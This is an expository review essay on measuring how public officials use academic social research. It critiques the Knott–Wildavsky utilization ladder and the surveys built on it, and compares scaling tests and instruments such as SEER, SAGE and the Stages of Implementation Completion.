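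Cherney, Head and Boreham (2011), in *Perspectives of academic social scientists on the benefits and impact of knowledge*, gave preliminary results for 693 academics: 81 fellows of the Academy of the Social Sciences in Australia and 612 people from a list of Australian Research Council grant winners. Selecting academics this way made the sample more successful than average, whereas the Canadian team had written to everyone in the departments it covered.

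Of the 693 academics, 482 (70 percent) passed transmission, almost the same share as in Canada. Only 165 passed all of the first five stages, and 156 of those also passed application, which is 23 percent of the whole sample, compared with 34 percent in Canada. The difference may come from the pass mark. Cherney and colleagues charted the share of academics who answered "always" or "usually" at each stage, and if they also used those answers as the pass mark, their test was stricter than the Canadian one. In that case the transmission figures probably match by coincidence, because a more accomplished sample offset the stricter test.

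The academics who passed the transmission stage had held more grants than those who failed it, an average of 3.17 against 2.07. They were also more likely to say that they usually or always directed their research at policymakers (62 percent against 26 percent). Journal articles were important to 93 percent of those who passed and 94 percent of those who failed, so academics who send their work to officials evidently don't do so because they care less about publishing.

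Contact with users seemed to matter more than it had in Canada. In the Queensland data, researchers with stronger links to users were more likely to pass the application stage as well as the transmission stage. Cherney, Head and colleagues (2015) likewise concluded in *The utilisation of social science research* that more intense interaction between academics and users increases uptake. But the two countries' results may not conflict, because the studies seem to have compared different groups. Only nine people in Queensland reached the last stage and failed it, and the percentages the table gives for "failures" at that stage could not come from a group of nine. The team seems to have compared the 156 people at the top with everyone below them, including people who had never sent their research to anyone. The Canadian models compared people at neighbouring stages, who are much more alike.

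*Use of academic social research by public officials* (Cherney, Head and colleagues, 2015) analysed replies from 2,084 officials in policy-related jobs in Australian government agencies. The officials named colleagues as their most important source of information and the one they consulted most often, according to The Social Care Elf's summary for practitioners, *How do policy makers use research evidence?* They also rated university researchers as important but consulted them much less. About 58 percent used electronic databases of research, and many said they lacked the time to read relevant studies.

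Working in an agency that valued research raised uptake much more than a lack of individual skill reduced it. This fits the Canadian officials' results, where the work setting was also a good predictor. These findings suggest that a ladder score partly reflects the office where a person works, even if all the questions are about the individual.

### Do producers and users disagree?

Ferguson, Head and colleagues, writing about the same project, reported that only 16 percent of the officials said university research had regularly influenced policy changes in their unit. They saw a disparity between this figure and what academics believed about their own impact. The academics' pass counts also suggest a disparity. At least 165 of the 693, or 24 percent, claimed influence on the choices of people who use research, not counting anyone who claimed influence after failing an earlier stage.

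Academics may well exaggerate their influence, but these figures can't establish that, because the academics and the officials were answering about different things. Suppose there are 100 academics and 1,000 policy units, and each academic regularly influences the policies of a different unit. If every academic and one official from each unit answer truthfully, 100 percent of the academics will report influence, but only 10 percent of the officials will.

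The cut-off matters here as well. An official who remembers two policies in five years that drew on university research would probably not say this happens "regularly". She might have said "sometimes", which would have counted as a pass in the Canadian survey of scholars. A fair test of whether producers and users disagree would choose particular reports and ask each report's author and recipients the same questions.

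The two groups agreed more than one might expect on the reasons for low uptake. Almost half of the officials thought that academics made too little effort to contact them or spread their findings. Many academics accepted that such work takes time and effort, and complained that universities don't reward it. Officials also said that research was hard to get, arrived too late or came in an unsuitable form. Both groups mentioned staff turnover or the lack of chances to build relationships.

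Newman, Cherney and Head (2015), in *Do Policy Makers Use Academic Research?*, used the officials' survey and 126 interviews to question the common idea that academics and policymakers form two separate communities. They found that interaction varied, with some officials valuing and using academic research much more than others. An average for all officials conceals this variation. On this evidence, a figure of 16 percent is more likely to mean that a minority of officials use research often and many others hardly at all than that everyone has a small chance of encountering useful research.

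### What can people report about themselves?

All of these numbers come from questionnaire answers. Landry and colleagues wanted a scale based on observable behaviour, but they collected scholars' beliefs about that behaviour instead of observing it. Only the transmission statement concerned something the scholars themselves had done.

Cognition had the highest pass rate in the Canadian table, at 92 percent, and it is one of the stages that scholars are least able to judge. People who have sent a report to an official may assume that the official read it unless they hear otherwise. Some of the Australian officials said they had no time to read relevant studies, so that assumption may be wrong.

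Officials know more about their own reading, but they also have reasons to misjudge it. Most would like to think that their work rests on evidence, and answering "rarely" can feel like admitting a fault. Few of the officials Weiss interviewed could describe a specific use of research even when pressed, and a questionnaire that offers a choice between "rarely" and "usually" doesn't require an example.

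Surveys can also underestimate use. If officials get most of their information from colleagues, some will use findings without knowing where they came from. An official who hears from a colleague that small classes help young pupils may base a policy on it and still answer "never" to every question about university research.

In both Canadian surveys, the same people supplied the predictors and the outcome on the same form, so errors in their answers may be related, which would distort the results for the predictors more than unrelated errors would. A scholar who thinks well of her own work will tend to say both that practitioners find it credible and that it influences them. Receptivity will then predict influence even if her optimism caused both answers. Receptivity did not predict application at all, which counts slightly against this explanation, because general optimism should have affected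 that answer as much as the others. But only 48 scholars failed at that stage, which makes any effect hard to detect.

The people who replied may also differ from those who did not. Scholars whose work has had some practical effect have more reason to fill in the questionnaire. If none of the Canadian non-respondents had reached application, the true share would be about 13 percent instead of 34. The Social Care Elf points out that the Queensland team relied on agencies to pass its questionnaire to suitable staff, so it could not tell how well the 2,084 officials represented their colleagues. Nine agencies had joined the project as partners, and agencies with no interest in research would probably not have joined. The 16 percent figure may therefore be too high for the public service as a whole.

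Some of the answers would be easy to check. A researcher could take fifty scholars who say that practitioners cite their work, ask each for the title of one document that does, and look for the citation. If forty-five of the citations turned up, the survey's figure for the reference stage would deserve some trust. If only twenty did, the researcher would know roughly how much to discount it. Answers about cognition and influence would be harder to check, because the researcher would have to talk to the officials.

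## Do the stages come in the order the ladder assumes?

On a strictly cumulative scale, anyone who reaches a stage has passed every earlier one. Only on such a scale can readers safely assume, as they probably will, that an official who reached the influence stage also received, read, discussed and cited the research. The grid shows the seven answer patterns that are possible on a strictly cumulative scale, followed by three of the 57 that are not.

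| Reception | Cognition | Discussion | Reference | Effort | Influence | Fits the ladder? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | no | no | no | no | yes |
| yes | no | no | no | no | no | yes |
| yes | yes | no | no | no | no | yes |
| yes | yes | yes | no | no | no | yes |
| yes | yes | yes | yes | no | no | yes |
| yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | no | yes |
| yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
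| no | yes | no | no | no | no | no: cognition without reception |
| yes | yes | no | yes | no | no | no: reference without discussion |
| yes | yes | yes | yes | no | yes | no: influence without effort |

### The officials' answers

In 2003, Landry, Lamari and Amara published answers from 833 Canadian officials that allow a partial test of the order. The officials chose among several frequencies, so the test needs a cutoff. The table counts "sometimes" or more often as passing a stage, the same cutoff the Laval group used for the scholars.

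| Stage | Officials who passed | Share of 833 | Fewest who passed this stage but failed the one before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reception | 428 | 51% | |
| Cognition | 672 | 81% | 244 |
| Discussion | 220 | 26% | 0 |
| Reference (citation) | 416 | 50% | 196 |
| Effort | 352 | 42% | 0 |
| Influence | 395 | 47% | 43 |

On a cumulative scale, the number who pass cannot rise from one stage to the next, but here it rises three times. 428 officials passed reception and 672 passed cognition, so at least 244 passed cognition without passing reception. By the same subtraction, at least 196 cited research without passing discussion, and at least 43 reported influence without passing effort.

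These groups may overlap, because one official can break the order in several places. At least 244 officials, or 29 percent of the sample, broke it at least once. The order also breaks between stages that are further apart. Of the 395 officials who passed the influence stage, at least 175 failed the discussion stage.

All these figures are minimums, because more officials may have broken the order than we can prove from the totals. For example, 416 officials passed reference and 352 passed effort. The 352 who pressed for research may all have cited it too, but 417 officials failed reference, so it is also possible that none of the 352 had cited any.

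### How much does the wording explain?

Nobody can read a report that never reached them, so the 244 officials in the largest break must have received the research they read. The cognition question asked officials only about research they had already received. An official who gets one study a year and reads it carefully could answer "rarely" to reception and "always" to cognition, and so be counted among the 244, although that study went through the two stages in the right order. All 244 could have answered this way.

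Similarly, an official could report influence without effort because the influence question was about the official's unit, where a colleague may have made the effort.

The 196 people who cited research without discussing it are harder to explain away. An analyst who writes briefing papers alone can regularly cite studies without attending a meeting about any of them, and the definitions don't suggest that the meeting should come first. However, the Laval group added the discussion stage themselves, and a version without it would not have this problem. If that stage were removed and the other two questions were reworded, the totals might show no forced breaks.

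This is a reasonable defence of the idea that a given study moves through the stages in order, but a weaker defence of the scores, because the utilization index adds up the answers as the officials gave them. Inferring from a pass in cognition that an official at least sometimes receives research would be wrong for more than a third of the 672.

### Why alpha and the scholars' counts cannot settle it

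Landry and colleagues call their scale validated and say they had tested an earlier index for reliability. For the officials, the evidence they report is a Cronbach's alpha of 0.89, which would be the same if the stages were in reverse order.

Such a value could also come from questions that measure two different things because, as Tavakol and Dennick point out, a test of several things need not have a lower alpha than a test of one. Suppose reception, cognition and discussion measure how studious an official is, while reference, effort and influence measure how active she is in policy. If the correlations are 0.8 within each group of three and 0.4 between the groups, alpha is 0.88. Officials who have nothing to do with university research may also raise alpha. If they answer "does not apply" to everything, they strengthen the correlations among all six questions but provide no evidence about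 order.

In the 1998 survey of scholars, the counts fall from 868 at transmission to 412 at application. The team dropped anyone who failed a stage from the later counts, so the counts would have fallen whatever order the stages came in. If the 1,229 scholars had tossed a coin for each answer, the same method would have given falling counts of about 615, 307, 154, 77, 38 and 19. The team asked every scholar about all six stages, so the questionnaires could show how many of the 361 who failed transmission still said that practitioners applied their work, but the published counts leave this out.

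### Guttman's coefficient

A proper test needs each person's full set of answers. The oldest one uses Louis Guttman's coefficient of reproducibility, which measures how well a person's place on the scale predicts their individual answers:

reproducibility = 1 − (errors ÷ total answers)

By convention, a cumulative scale needs a coefficient of reproducibility of at least 0.90. *Example of a Guttman Scale Analysis*, a teaching sheet from California State University, Northridge, shows ten people's answers to five agree-or-disagree questions. Seven people's answers fit the cumulative order. The other three people's answers appear below, with "yes" for agreement.

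| Person | Answers to questions 1 to 5 | Fewest changes that would give a permitted pattern | Mismatches with the pattern their total predicts (yes, yes, yes, no, no) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | yes, no, yes, no, yes | 2 | 2 |
| 6 | yes, yes, no, no, yes | 1 | 2 |
| 7 | yes, no, yes, yes, no | 1 | 2 |
| Total | | 4 | 6 |

There are 50 answers, so reproducibility is 0.92 by the first count and 0.88 by the second. CSUN uses a third method, which ranks the people, draws a line through the ranking for each question, and counts as errors any disagreements above the line and agreements below it. This gives five errors and a coefficient of 0.90. The same ten people's answers therefore pass, fail or barely pass, depending on how the researcher defines an error.

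A high coefficient can also be easy to reach. In this example, someone who knew nothing about the people and always guessed the more common answer to each question would be right 60 percent of the time. Five of the ten people gave the same answer to every question, so they would fit the scale whatever the order of the questions. Without them, the coefficient drops to 0.80. Linacre (2000), in *Guttman Coefficients and Rasch Data*, found in simulations that reproducibility depends heavily on how widely people are spread along the scale, and concluded that such coefficients help little in judging data quality.

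The officials' totals illustrate the weakness, because the ladder could in principle reach the conventional 0.90 with 29 percent of the officials breaking its order. The three breaks involve separate pairs of questions, so at least 244 + 196 + 43 = 483 of the 4,998 answers would have to change before everyone fitted the ladder. Reproducibility is therefore at most 0.903. The true figure is probably lower, because this limit is based on the fewest breaks consistent with the totals.

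As Linacre explains, the first step in this test is to sort the questions by how many people pass them. For the officials, that order would be cognition, reception, reference, influence, effort and discussion. A good result would then support a scale on which attending a meeting is the highest form of use. To test the ladder itself, the researcher has to keep the stages in the ladder's order.

### Mokken scaling and item response models

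Later methods allow for some accidental departures from the order. They assume that the more inclined an official is to use research, the more likely she is to pass the question for any given stage. The curve that relates her general level of use to that probability is called an item response function.

Mokken scaling, which the Dutch political scientist Rob Mokken introduced in 1971, makes few assumptions about the shape of these curves. *A tutorial on how to do a Mokken scale analysis* (Sijtsma and van der Ark, 2017) describes two versions. The weaker one requires that the questions measure one thing, that no curve falls as the level of use rises, and that answers to different questions are unrelated among people at the same level. If the data fit, researchers can rank people by their total scores. The stronger version also requires that the curves never cross. The questions then have the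 same order of difficulty for everyone, which statisticians call invariant item ordering.

A ladder requires invariant item ordering, which means that the stages have the same order of difficulty for everyone. Suppose citing research is harder than discussing it for officials who seldom use research, but easier for those who use it often. Total scores might still rank the officials correctly, but neither stage would come first for all of them. Researchers often skip this check. Sijtsma and van der Ark found that, of 91 recent articles reporting a Mokken analysis, 97 percent gave scalability coefficients, such as Loevinger's *H*, but only 22 percent reported on invariant item ordering. They also note that item response curves often cross in real data.

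The Rasch model, named after the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch, gives every curve the same shape. It assigns each person a level and each question a difficulty on one common scale:

chance of passing = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(difficulty − level))

An official whose level equals a stage's difficulty has a 50 percent chance of passing it. An official one unit above that difficulty has a 73 percent chance, and one two units above has an 88 percent chance. If the model fitted the officials' answers, researchers could use it to estimate how much harder the effort stage is than the influence stage, with a margin of error, and judge whether the reversal between them could be due to sampling error.

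A limited search found no study that applied any of these tests to Knott and Wildavsky's stages, though one may exist. Researchers have designed similar scales with the test in mind. *Assessing the STEM landscape*, a study of whether university teachers adopt evidence-based methods, describes yes-or-no questions for five stages of adoption, with one question per stage chosen after a pilot. The answers were intended from the start to form a Guttman scale.

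Even a good fit to a cumulative scale would not show that one stage leads to the next. Nearly everyone who owns a piano also owns a kettle, so questions about owning each would form an excellent cumulative scale, but nobody needs a kettle to get a piano. *The Puzzling Unidimensionality of DSM-5 Substance Use Disorder Diagnoses*, an article about diagnosing addiction, describes two ways a real sequence can produce such a scale. One is a rule, as when universities require a bachelor's degree before a doctorate. The other is a chain of causes that always run in the same order, as when exposure to HIV leads to infection and infection leads to AIDS. The step from receiving a report to reading it is close to the first kind, because it is true almost by definition. The steps from reading to citing and from effort to influence would have to be of the second kind, and someone would have to show that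 the earlier stage helps bring about the later one. The most direct evidence would be the dates on which a report arrived, an official first cited it, and the decision followed.

### Knowledge that seeps and decisions that build up

Carol Weiss doubted that there was usually a sequence of stages that could be dated. The title of her 1980 article names both knowledge creep, in which findings and ideas from many sources gradually enter officials' thinking, and decision accretion, in which policy builds up from small steps.

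Creep is a problem for the lower stages because it leaves no single study to follow. One official Weiss interviewed described taking in a series of related studies and using them later. Another found it very difficult to tell what had come from scientific articles and what from television, newspapers or a book. If an official reads a dozen studies of out-patient care over ten years and comes to favour out-patient clinics, the studies have together influenced the official, but it would be arbitrary to say which of them reached the influence stage.

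Accretion is a problem for the upper stages, which require a recognisable decision. Weiss gives the example of a state agency that runs short of space and moves to a suburban office with poor public transport. In effect, it has decided to employ fewer people from the inner city, even while its equal opportunity office is trying to recruit more minority staff. Someone in that office might know the research on commuting and employment well, but if everyone treats the move as a question of floor space, she may never have occasion to cite it.

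Officials sometimes decide before they look for research. Fifteen percent of Weiss's sample mentioned looking for research to document their arguments, often before a budget hearing. These officials then received, read and cited the research in the usual order, but they had already made the choice that the ladder puts last.

Some of the interviews fit the ladder. A federal official said that data showing most alcoholics could be treated as out-patients had affected the institute's emphasis on out-patient services. The same official linked evaluations of aftercare to a rule that made aftercare mandatory for hospital accreditation. There may have been more such cases than the interviews reveal, since Weiss also found that when nothing happened for months after officials proposed something, they could lose sight of the connection between their proposal and the eventual policy. Creep is also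 easier to reconcile with the 1980 stages, where reference means a changed outlook, than with the Canadian surveys, where reference means a citation. Her account shows, however, that a study can change policy without leaving evidence that it passed through the stages.

### When users help to make the research

The ladder starts when finished research reaches an official, but some officials are involved before that. Dutch municipalities, for instance, must write a health policy every four years based on local epidemiological research. An official might help plan the local survey and ask for questions about loneliness because the council is considering a visiting scheme for old people. She would then have discussed the research, and perhaps drafted a policy around it, before there was a report to receive.

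This kind of involvement is common. *Looking for interaction* (de Goede, van Bon-Martens and colleagues, 2012) surveyed 155 local health officials and found that 38 percent had taken part in the research process at some point. For this large minority, reception was not the first contact with research. The survey also found that 52 percent said epidemiologists from the regional health service had been involved in making the policy. Officials who had taken part in the research reported more instrumental use and more symbolic use, but they may have been keener on research to begin with, so the survey can't show that taking part caused the extra use.

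De Goede and colleagues had considered using the ladder in this survey but decided against it, because officials in their earlier case studies had used the same research in several different ways. In *Pathways to "Evidence-Informed" Policy and Practice* (2005), Shelley Bowen and Anthony Zwi warn that stage models can make policymaking look logical and linear, when people adapt evidence to their circumstances throughout the process. The finding a council acts on may then differ from the one it received, which makes it unclear whether the original research has moved up the ladder or been replaced by something else.

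They also describe a case in which politics mattered more than any earlier stage. A Conservative government in Britain dismissed the 1980 Black report on health inequalities despite its extensive evidence. Almost twenty years later, a new inquiry into the same subject led to policies, largely because the government of the day wanted them. Knowing in the 1980s that ministers had received the Black report would have been little help in predicting when anyone would act.

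Bowen and Zwi nevertheless organise their account in three stages: finding evidence, using it and putting it into practice. In their account, values, politics and the capacity of organisations affect each stage, and they expect evidence to change along the way. A loose sequence like this is much easier to defend than six cumulative stages, but a reader could not infer from one grade which earlier stages the research had passed.

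## Which kinds of use have no stage, and can other instruments record them?

Even when research passes through the stages in order, a scale records only the kinds of use it has stages for. In 2010, de Goede and colleagues compared the seven stages with the three kinds of use. They matched instrumental use with the top two stages, implementation and impact. They matched conceptual use with reference, the stage at which research changes an official's outlook. Symbolic use did not seem to fit any stage.

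The match for instrumental use is debatable, since a council that adopts a recommendation because of a study has already used the study instrumentally. Symbolic use fits poorly on any scale of stages, because the stages describe how far research has been taken up, while symbolic use depends on why someone used it. Suppose two health directors present the report on care homes to their county boards in the same words. The report convinced one of them. The other promised cooled rooms to the care workers' union last year and would have presented any report that supported the idea. Both have reached the effort stage, although only the second used the report symbolically.

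The Canadian surveys, where "reference" means citation, have no stage for conceptual use either. The housing analyst would still score 33 on the utilization index even if her reading had changed everything she believed about housing. A colleague who prepares budget testimony might always receive, read, discuss and cite research, and press others to use it, but only to defend decisions his department has already made. He would score 81 out of 105 even if he answered "never" to the question about influence.

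Symbolic use can also score very low. An agency that wants to put off a decision may commission a two-year study and leave the report unread when it arrives. On the ladder, this agency reaches only reception, the same stage as one whose staff were too busy to read the report, although the study had already served its purpose by delaying the decision.

### Measuring the kinds separately

One remedy is to drop the stages and ask about each kind of use. *New Evidence on Instrumental, Conceptual, and Symbolic Utilization of University Research* (Amara, Ouimet and Landry, 2004) did this with 833 Canadian officials. They are probably the same officials surveyed for the utilization index, since the number matches and two of the same researchers worked on both. *Determinants of using children's mental health research in policymaking* (2021) dates the survey to 1998 and gives a response rate of 35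 percent.

Amara and colleagues found that all three kinds of use were fairly frequent, with large differences between policy areas. Conceptual use was the most common, as de Goede and colleagues note in their 2012 article. Agencies that put resources into research use, and officials who had more contact with researchers, tended to report more of every kind. This complicates the advice to build agencies' capacity to receive research. If symbolic use also rises with capacity, an increase in an agency's total use doesn't show that research is changing more of its decisions.

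Later studies also found that conceptual use was the most common kind. In 2012, Zardo and Collie surveyed 372 public health policymakers in the Australian state of Victoria. About 50 percent had used academic research conceptually in the past year, 45 percent instrumentally and 19 percent tactically, meaning to justify a position or persuade others. *Type, frequency and purpose of information used to inform public health policy* (2015) reports that policymakers used other types of information more often instrumentally than conceptually. In the William T. Grant Foundation's published content analysis of US federal policymaking on childhood obesity, conceptual use appeared in 68 percent of 6,684 instances of research use. The Canadian ladder surveys had no stage for conceptual use, which may be the most common kind.

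The figures for symbolic use deserve less trust because they depend on officials admitting that they cited a study to defend a decision made on other grounds. That is less flattering than saying the study improved their understanding.

Amara and colleagues asked only one question about each kind of use. De Goede and colleagues wrote two or three questions per kind for their survey of Dutch health officials and checked whether the answers within each kind were consistent. Cronbach's alpha was 0.84 for the three questions on conceptual use, 0.66 for the two on symbolic use, and only 0.23 for the two on instrumental use.

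To measure instrumental use, the team asked officials whether the research had led them to start new activities and whether it had led them to stop existing ones. Ninety-one percent said that stopping activities did not apply to them, compared with 43 percent for starting new ones. Both are clear cases of acting on research, but councils evidently start activities in response to it much more often than they stop them. The team dropped the question about stopping, which made the measure more usable but meant it would miss a council whose only response to a study was to close a useless programme.

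The symbolic questions have a different weakness. One was about whether the research had enabled officials to question existing policies. An official who reads that a policy is failing and says so could answer yes without using the research symbolically.

Separate measures can still show patterns that a single score would hide. Conceptual use was higher where an epidemiologist had taken part in the policy process and presented the findings. It was not clearly linked to officials' involvement in the research, which was associated with the other two kinds of use. If both results hold up, presenting findings makes sense for researchers who want officials to understand a problem, but researchers who want a new programme would do better to involve officials earlier.

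### SEER: a questionnaire for policymakers

SEER (Seeking, Engaging with and Evaluating Research) is a questionnaire for people who work on health policy. It gives searching for studies and judging their quality their own scores, separate from the score for use. This avoids the dispute over whether reading counts as use, because anyone who thinks it does can look at both sets of scores.

The section on use covers the previous six months. Policymakers rate how much they used research, from 1 for none to 6 for extensive, at each of four points in making a policy: setting the agenda, developing the policy, implementing it and evaluating it. Their highest rating becomes the score for extent. Four yes/no questions then cover the kinds of use:

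- conceptual: to understand an issue
- instrumental: to decide on the content or direction of a policy or programme
- tactical: to persuade others to a point of view or course of action
- imposed: to meet an organisation's requirements to use research

Imposed use is not one of the three usual kinds of use, but it is easy to recognise. It occurs, for example, when a ministry's template has a compulsory section headed "Evidence" and someone cites research to fill it in. On the Canadian ladder, those citations count towards the reference stage.

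SEER's tactical question covers more than symbolic use. A health director who believes the heat report and uses it to win over her board has used research to persuade, and so has the director who only wanted to please the union. SEER can therefore record persuasion but, like the ladder, can't distinguish people who believe the research from those who use it opportunistically.

In *Development and validation of SEER (Seeking, Engaging with and Evaluating Research)*, Brennan, McKenzie and colleagues (2017) tested the questionnaire in 12 Australian organisations. Of the 272 people they invited, 150 completed at least part of it, and 142 of those had worked on a policy or programme in the previous six months. Three to four weeks later the team invited 105 of them to fill it in again, and 57 did.

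The score for extent held up fairly well. Its correlation between the two occasions was 0.65, a little below the usual threshold of 0.7. The yes/no questions did much worse. For these the team used Cohen's kappa, which compares how often people gave the same answer twice with how often they would have done so by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. The question about tactical use scored 0.15, with a margin of error that includes zero. Each time, 84 percent of respondents said yes, so about 73 percent would have repeated their answer by chance. A kappa of 0.15 means about 77 percent repeated it, so nearly a quarter changed their answer within about a month.

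Brennan and colleagues point out that kappa tends to be low when almost everyone gives the same answer, as they did for three of the four kinds. But this doesn't explain the result for imposed use, where the answers split almost evenly and kappa was still only 0.43. Some people's use may really have changed, since the six-month period had moved forward by a few weeks. Many were probably also unsure what they had used research for. In any case, questions to which 85 or 90 percent answer yes barely distinguish one official from another.

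Unlike the ladder, SEER includes conceptual use and doesn't assume any order. However, its questions all cover research in general, so it doesn't show how far any particular study was taken up. Because it takes the highest rating, it also hides how widely someone used research. A policymaker who used research extensively to evaluate a programme, but not at all to design it, gets the top score. SEER has spread from Australia to Denmark and, according to *Building bridges* (2024), to Kuwait.

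### SAGE: scoring a document with the person who wrote it

SEER has a companion called SAGE (Staff Assessment of Engagement with Evidence), an interview about a real policy document. *Organisational capacity and its relationship to research use* (2018) explains that the interviewer talks to the person most involved in producing a document from the last six months. The interviewer asks how that person looked for and judged research, whether they dealt with researchers, and how the research contributed to the document.

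Scorers then read the transcript with the document or its reference list and tick off actions on a checklist. Each action earns points, which the developers based on more than 50 experts' choices about what matters most for evidence-informed policy. For example, searching academic databases earns 2.83 points and searching reports from outside academic journals earns 1.42, so someone who did both scores 4.25 out of 9 for searching. There are ten scores in all, including one for each of SEER's four kinds of use.

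SAGE defines tactical use more narrowly than SEER does, as persuading others to support a decision already made. SAGE's interviewer can also find out when the decision was made, which a yes/no question can't establish. SAGE therefore comes closer than the other instruments to recording symbolic use, provided the author is candid.

*Using conjoint analysis to develop a system of scoring policymakers' use* (2015) overstates what citations show by presenting the document as an objective check on instrumental use because it explicitly refers to research. A reference proves that the author knew of a study, but an official who cites research only for budget hearings leaves the same references as one who followed the findings, so an interview is needed to tell them apart.

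*Preliminary testing of the reliability and feasibility of SAGE* (Makkar, Williamson and colleagues, 2017) examined whether different scorers would agree, using 60 interviews from six Australian health agencies. Nine senior researchers scored 20 interviews each, so that three of them scored each interview, and two coders without that expertise scored all 60. The table gives the results for the four kinds of use beside those for SEER. The SAGE figures estimate the reliability of a single scorer, with values below 0.4 counted as poor and values from 0.6 as good. They are not on the same scale as kappa.

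| Kind of use | SEER: answered yes | SEER: kappa over 3–4 weeks | SAGE: one expert | SAGE: one coder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conceptual | 89% | 0.24 | 0.35 | 0.62 |
| Instrumental | 85% | 0.49 | 0.25 | 0.62 |
| Tactical | 84% | 0.15 | 0.47 | 0.74 |
| Imposed | 47% | 0.43 | 0.62 | 0.76 |

The experts agreed least about instrumental use, which most people treat as the plainest kind. Their scores differed considerably even though they had the transcript, the document and a written definition. Makkar and colleagues suggest that the experts fell back on their own rules, drawn from their knowledge of particular fields, while the coders kept to the instructions. If so, the coders' figures show that people can apply the checklist consistently, but not that the checklist is right.

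The figures may also make SAGE look better than it is. Before anyone scored the transcripts, Makkar moved each passage to the section where it seemed to belong, such as conceptual use or instrumental use. Deciding which kind of use a passage describes is a large part of scoring, and Makkar had already done it for the scorers. Makkar and colleagues acknowledge that this step could have biased the results.

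Scores also shouldn't be compared across kinds of use, because each kind has its own checklist, scored out of 9. In these interviews tactical use averaged 5.79, against 4.12 for instrumental and 3.81 for conceptual use, but this doesn't mean that officials used research more to defend decisions than to learn from it.

SAGE takes far more work than a questionnaire. A ladder survey can reach a thousand officials by post, but every SAGE score requires an interview, a transcript and a trained reader. *How was research engaged with and used* (2019) reports the largest application here, covering 131 documents. SAGE also starts from finished documents, so it misses any research that changed an official's thinking without contributing to a document.

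Repeated interviews could fill that gap. The William T. Grant Foundation describes how a research team followed three partnerships between researchers and school districts from 2013 to 2015. The team interviewed district leaders twice a year, read the districts' policy documents and observed meetings, looking for "big ideas" from research on teaching mathematics. If a leader starts to describe a problem in terms she did not use a year earlier, that is evidence, though not proof, of reference in its 1980 sense.

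### Scales that grade practice

Two other instruments start where the Canadian surveys stop. They apply once an organisation has decided to try a new practice, and they measure how well established the practice has become.

Gene Hall and colleagues published Levels of Use in 1975 to study how teachers take up new methods. An interviewer places each person at one of eight levels. The lowest three are non-use, orientation (finding out about the method) and preparation. At the next level, mechanical use, people get through the work day by day, with little time to reflect. The top four levels are settling into a routine, refining the method to get better results, coordinating its use with colleagues, and looking for major changes or alternatives.

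Suppose the county's inspectors now measure temperatures in care homes every July. One follows the instruction sheet exactly. Another has noticed that upstairs rooms are hottest in the evening and has adjusted her visits accordingly. On the 1980 ladder, both are part of the same implementation, but Levels of Use puts them at different levels. It doesn't record whether either inspector is drawing on research, though. Both could be doing what their manager told them without knowing that a study of heat deaths exists.

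The other instrument, the Stages of Implementation Completion, relies on dates. Chamberlain, Brown and Saldana developed it while 51 counties in California and Ohio considered a foster care programme for young people with severe behavioural problems (*Observational measure of implementation progress in community based settings*, 2011). Its eight stages run from a county's first contact with the programme's developers to certification as a competent provider. Each stage contains several activities, such as hiring the first staff member or placing the first child, and an evaluator records the date of each.

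The dates produce three separate scores: the last stage in which the county completed any activity, the number of days it spent in each stage, and the share of each stage's activities it completed. Two counties that reached the top would have the same grade on a ladder, but they moved through the stages at different speeds. One took 1,211 days in all. It planned for almost two years, then placed its first child within about 60 days of finishing its plans. The other planned for just over eight months but took 1,788 days in all. A third county dropped out at the planning stage after completing only three of that stage's eight activities.

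Counties could skip activities or do them out of order, and the stages could overlap. The dated records preserve all of this, so they offer the kind of evidence needed to test the ladder's order. However, during development the team removed some activities because sites often skipped them, and merged 12 stages into eight. These changes make progress look more orderly than it was.

The early stages seem to help predict whether a site will start providing services. OSLC's *SIC*, a page from the research centre that developed the instrument, reports that sites that completed the activities thoroughly and fairly quickly were the most likely to do so. Developers have since adapted the instrument to other programmes, and CTBH's *The Stages of Implementation Completion (SIC)* (2024), a workshop summary, describes a version with 46 dated steps.

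The instrument can replace the ladder only in a narrow range of cases, because someone must first turn the research into a programme with known steps. The Dutch health reports that concluded only that "something must be done" contain no steps for an evaluator to put dates to. The instrument also does not record changed thinking or symbolic use. A county that took up a programme purely to look modern would get full marks if it carried out the steps. Chamberlain and colleagues add that the scores do not show why a site skipped an activity, how well it did the others, or how many people the service reached.

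### How good are the questionnaires?

Most studies of research use rely on simpler measures than these instruments. For example, Chagnon, Pouliot and colleagues (2010), in *Comparison of determinants of research knowledge utilization by practitioners and administrators*, asked 447 staff of a Quebec youth centre a single question about how often they had used research results in the past two years. Eighteen percent answered "frequently". An Australian survey in the same field, which Chagnon and colleagues cite, found that 62 percent of practitioners used research often or always. Without a breakdown by stage or kind of use, a reader can't tell whether the Australians used more research or defined use more loosely.

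*A systematic review of the psychometric properties of self-report research utilization measures* (Squires, Estabrooks and colleagues, 2011) screened 42,770 titles and included 97 healthcare studies, which used 60 different measures. Thirty-nine of the measures were single questions, each written by one team for one study. Only 36 of the studies defined research use, and only eight gave respondents a definition.

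An exception was a set of questions by Carole Estabrooks, who co-wrote the review. It covers instrumental, conceptual, persuasive and overall use separately, and gives a definition and examples before each question. The same group later built a longer scale for conceptual use alone. *Validation of the conceptual research utilization scale* (Squires, Estabrooks and colleagues, 2011) reports a test of that scale on 707 healthcare aides in 30 Canadian nursing homes.

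Only a third of the 97 studies reported any evidence of reliability, nearly always Cronbach's alpha. Alpha was above 0.70 in 29 of 31 studies, but Squires and colleagues suspect that researchers with lower values did not report them. Only three studies gave the same people the questionnaire twice. This matters because unstable answers can otherwise go unnoticed. The SEER team discovered that its yes/no questions were unstable only by going back to the respondents.

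For validity, meaning evidence that scores can bear the interpretation people give them, the review looked for four kinds of support:

- the questions cover the subject properly
- respondents understand them as intended
- the answers relate to one another as the theory predicts
- the scores relate to other things, such as attitudes to research, as expected

No measure had all four kinds of evidence. Six had three, 16 had two, 26 had one and 12 had none. These counts don't reflect the quality of the evidence, and each of the six measures with three kinds had been examined in only one study.

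One of the 60 was a questionnaire based on Knott and Wildavsky's ladder, which Belkhodja and colleagues gave to managers in Canadian health ministries and regional authorities. It had one question for each of the seven original stages, including implementation and impact. Its alpha was 0.87, close to the value in the earlier Canadian surveys, and it had two of the four kinds of validity evidence. It was one of only two measures in the review that treated use as a process.

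Squires and colleagues criticise several other questionnaires for counting reading research as use, because they think reading only makes use more likely. They do not apply this criticism to the ladder questionnaire, though two of its seven questions are about receiving research and reading it.

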